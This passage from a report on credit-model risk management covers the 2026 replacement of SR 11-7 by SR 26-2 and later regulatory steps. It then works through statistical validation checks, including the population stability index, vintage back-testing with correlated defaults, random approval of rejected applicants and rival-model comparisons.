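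SR 11-7 also called validation an important check in good economic conditions, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same guidance in 2017, mainly for the banks it supervises with at least $1 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* warns that people who use a model rarely challenge a result that benefits them, and may think the model is safe because its decisions have turned out well. Investors who bought Upstart's loans during the stimulus had little reason to ask why so few borrowers were defaulting.

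A bank that buys a model has to validate its own use of it. If the vendor withholds the code, the bank can still vary the inputs, compare the model with others and track the outcomes of its own loans.

### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, which the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may apply to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) but covers ordinary credit models, including those built with machine learning.

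Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but the agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. The wording has also become looser on several points that matter for detecting shortcuts.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its importance |
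| Outcomes persistently outside the acceptable range | The bank should redevelop the model | The bank considers whether to adjust or redevelop it |
| Back-testing | Necessary even after good held-out results | One option among several |
| Early-warning measures for slow outcomes | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Over-optimism in good economic times | Explicit warning | Not mentioned |

The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the agencies' reasons as supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. An OCC (2026) press release adds the aim of reducing "unnecessary burden". The law firm Davis Polk explains that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as law, and that many people found it both too prescriptive and unclear. *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports that the institute, a trade group, had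 complained that outdated supervisory frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity.

The complaint about burden has some merit, because a month spent reviewing a trivial model leaves a month less for an important one. But the 2011 text already told banks to match their effort to a model's importance. Much of the burden therefore probably came from how examiners applied the text, which the agencies could have changed without dropping the warnings about good times and held-out tests.

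The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit generative AI but wrong not to replace it. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, regardless of what the agencies called it.

For ordinary credit models, the loss of enforcement matters more than the exclusion of generative AI. An examiner who finds that a lender has never back-tested its model now has to connect that omission to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law. This is hardest while the loans are performing well, which is also when a back-test could prevent the most harm. The OCC's bulletin also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, the only withdrawn document devoted to that subject.

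### Later steps by regulators

The agencies promised in April to ask the industry for information about its use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

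State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, many of them far below the $30 billion mark. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. This material could fill part of the gap for small banks that buy loans or models from companies such as Upstart.

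On November 4, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, including systems that make credit decisions. It uses the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". The framework suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, but it creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). If a bank replaces a conventional credit model with a language model, this framework applies instead of the guidance for conventional models, and neither is binding.

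Opinions differ on whether this is enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. The federal agencies have left agentic AI out of their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach, an appeal Pape (2026) describes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

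### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires some of these checks. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own default estimates when calculating how much capital it must hold. For the largest euro-area banks, that supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB). The bank must regularly compare actual default rates with its estimates for each grade of borrower and analyse the reasons when the two differ by more than expected. The ECB can demand corrections, restrict a model's use or require more capital.

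The European rules are stricter than SR 26-2 but cover fewer models, because they apply only to those that set capital requirements. These models also affect lending, since a bank has to use the same ratings when it approves loans. But a bank that calculates its capital with the regulation's standard percentages can use a credit-scoring model that falls outside these particular rules. The difference from the United States is smaller for capital models, because American capital rules have explicit validation requirements for banks that use their own estimates, as the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance notes.

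### Checking the mix of scores

The population stability index measures how far the mix of applicants has moved since the lender built its model. The lender divides the scores into bands and records the share of the original applicants in each one, the expected share *e*. It then finds the share of recent applicants in the same band, the actual share *a*, and adds up the results for all the bands:

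PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

A band's contribution is never negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. A rise in one band therefore can't cancel a fall in another.

Suppose a lender expected 30% of applicants in its low-risk band, 40% in the middle and 30% in the high-risk band, but now finds 20%, 40% and 40%. The low-risk band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.20/0.30), or 0.041. The middle band contributes nothing, and the high-risk band contributes 0.10 × ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.029. The total is about 0.07. By convention, lenders investigate above 0.1 and treat anything above 0.25 as a major change, so they would not investigate this shift.

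Those limits don't depend on how many applicants the lender has. With ten bands and only 100 recent applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09. The limits also don't depend on how much money is at stake. In the table, the three bands start with default rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, and in the last row each rate has risen by half.

| Situation | Share in low / middle / high band | Index | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
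|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the lender built the model | 30% / 40% / 30% | 0 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| More high-risk applicants | 20% / 40% / 40% | 0.07 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Same mix, but each score means more risk | 30% / 40% / 30% | 0 | 5.6% | 8.4% |

The index rises when the lender attracts riskier applicants, even if the model predicts their defaults correctly, and it can stay at zero when the model is badly wrong. Changing the bands or lowering the alarm level would not fix this, because the calculation uses no outcomes. The mortgage models failed in a similar way once lenders stopped checking applicants.

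Lenders can apply the same formula to each input, which may reveal a change that does not show up in the overall score, such as a jump in the share of applicants who have not documented their income. A shift in an input is a reason to investigate, but lenders need repayment records to tell whether the predictions are still right.

### Checking defaults by vintage

For a vintage check, the lender uses those records to group loans by the month or quarter of issue. It adds up the default probabilities the model gave the loans in each group and later compares the total with the number of defaults. Pooling all the loans instead can hide a problem when lending is growing. Suppose 160 of last year's 2,000 loans have defaulted, and the lender issued another 8,000 loans last month, none of which has had time to default. The overall default rate is 1.6%, although the rate for last year's loans has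 already reached 8%.

If a model gives each of 2,000 loans a 5% chance of default, the lender should expect 100 defaults. Assuming that borrowers default independently, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7

A count of 130 is about three standard errors too high. A result that extreme would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 500 vintages, so the lender would seem to have strong evidence against its model.

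But borrowers do not default independently. A recession or a factory closure can affect many of them at once. If *n* is the number of loans, *p* the chance of default and *ρ* the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the standard error becomes

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

A correlation of 0.002 between two borrowers would be almost impossible to notice, yet it raises the standard error for this vintage from 9.7 to about 22. The count of 130 is then only 1.4 standard errors above the expected number, which is not unusual. A larger vintage hardly helps, because all the borrowers live in the same economy. With 200,000 loans, the standard error would be about 20% of the expected number of defaults, compared with 22% for 2,000 loans.

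The lender loses money on the extra 30 defaults, whatever caused them. To find out whether the model or the economy is at fault, it can compare its loans with similar ones from other lenders. The 2011 guidance lists credit bureau data and models from industry consortia as possible benchmarks. Several bad vintages in a row are stronger evidence against the model when they span different economic conditions, though neighbouring vintages usually share most conditions.

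Vintage checks are also slow. If a model predicts default within two years, the lender cannot finish checking loans issued in December 2026 until December 2028. By then it may have used the model for eight more quarterly vintages. The early-warning measures in the 2011 guidance address this delay. For example, a lender can count borrowers who are 30 days late after three months and compare each vintage with earlier ones at the same age. If 1% of borrowers are normally late at that point, the lender expects 20 late borrowers in a vintage of 2,000, and 35 should prompt an investigation.

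Early-warning measures work only while the relationship between early missed payments and later defaults stays the same. Payment pauses weakened that relationship during the pandemic. Under the 2011 guidance, these measures supplement back-testing but do not replace it.

### Applicants the lender turned down

Even complete repayment records cover only the people who received loans. The lender finds out when an approved borrower defaults, but usually never learns that a rejected applicant would have repaid. A model that has become too strict can therefore show low defaults and good calibration on its approved loans while rejecting profitable customers.

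The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would reject. Suppose a lender earns $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on one that defaults. It breaks even at a default rate of about 10.7%, so it would normally reject the 10,000 applicants a year to whom the model gives a 15% chance of default. Instead, it approves 400 of them at random.

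If the model is right, about 60 of the 400 will default and the experiment will cost $96,000. If only 36 default, the rate is 9%, which is more than three standard errors below the predicted 15%, assuming the defaults are independent. The lender would then earn $38,400 on the sample and learn that it had been giving up about $960,000 a year by rejecting the whole group.

The lender has to choose the 400 at random. If loan officers pick them, they will favour applicants whose other details look reassuring, and those borrowers will do better than the rest. For the same reason, overrides are a poor substitute for an experiment. When the lender retrains its model, it should give each of the 400 loans a weight of 25, since each one represents 25 rejected applicants.

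The experiment also puts borrowers at risk, because a default can damage their credit records for years. A lender can limit the harm by offering small loans and excluding applicants who plainly could not afford the payments. The lender learns nothing about the applicants it excludes, but it would probably not want to lend to them anyway.

Lenders often use cheaper methods known as reject inference. They can estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers with similar scores. This assumes that rejected and approved people with the same recorded details carry the same risk, which is what the lender needs to test. Lenders can also check whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This provides real outcomes, but only for people another lender approved, perhaps on different terms.

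### Rival models and later periods

A lender can run a rival model alongside the one it uses. Suppose both models score the same 10,000 applicants. They agree on approving 6,000 and rejecting 2,000, the current model alone would approve 1,000, and the rival alone would approve the other 1,000. Because the lender follows the current model, it can track repayment by the 1,000 borrowers whom only that model approved. If 12% of them default, compared with 4% of those whom both models approved, the rival correctly rated them as riskier.

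The lender has no repayment data on the 1,000 people whom only the rival model would have approved, so the comparison can show the rival's better rejections but not its better approvals. To correct this, the lender can use the rival model to decide on a randomly chosen tenth of applicants, then compare the profit per applicant between that group and the rest.

The 2011 guidance warns banks not to rely too much on agreement between two models. Models trained on the same records can share a flaw. For example, if a scanner's stamp helped predict the correct answers in the training data, all fifty copies of a network would learn to use it. A comparison model is more informative if it uses different data or was built in a different period. Lenders can use an old version of their own model for this comparison, as Upstart could for its 2021 loans.

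A lender can test a model on later periods without issuing new loans. It picks a past date, trains the model only on information available by then, and scores the loans it issued afterwards. If the date is the end of 2022 and default takes up to two years to observe, the model can use complete outcomes only for loans issued by the end of 2020. Rajan and colleagues did not apply this limit when they refitted their mortgage models.

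A later-period test can detect a change in what a score means, which a random held-out test would hide by mixing loans from every year. But it covers only conditions that occurred in the later period. A test on loans issued and repaid between 2012 and 2019, for instance, includes no American recession. Lenders with older records can also test on loans made before 2008, but their products and customers may have changed so much since then that a poor result would be hard to interpret.

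### How well banks carry out these checks

American examiners keep their findings on individual banks confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many lenders back-test their credit models or how many models fail. The best public evidence comes from an ECB review that ended in 2021, after 200 on-site investigations of capital models at 65 banks. The ECB let the banks keep using their models but required many to correct deficiencies. Its decisions raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate required capital, by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount covered by the models it examined.

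The banks' own validators had therefore accepted many estimates that the supervisor found too low or too poorly supported. Validators may accept fewer such estimates in models that approve loans. Banks have a stronger incentive to find low estimates of risk in those models, because the error leads them to make bad loans, while in a capital model it saves them money.

Supervision under SR 11-7 did not guarantee effective challenge either. According to the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, a model showed that the bank had exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk. The bank then changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk.
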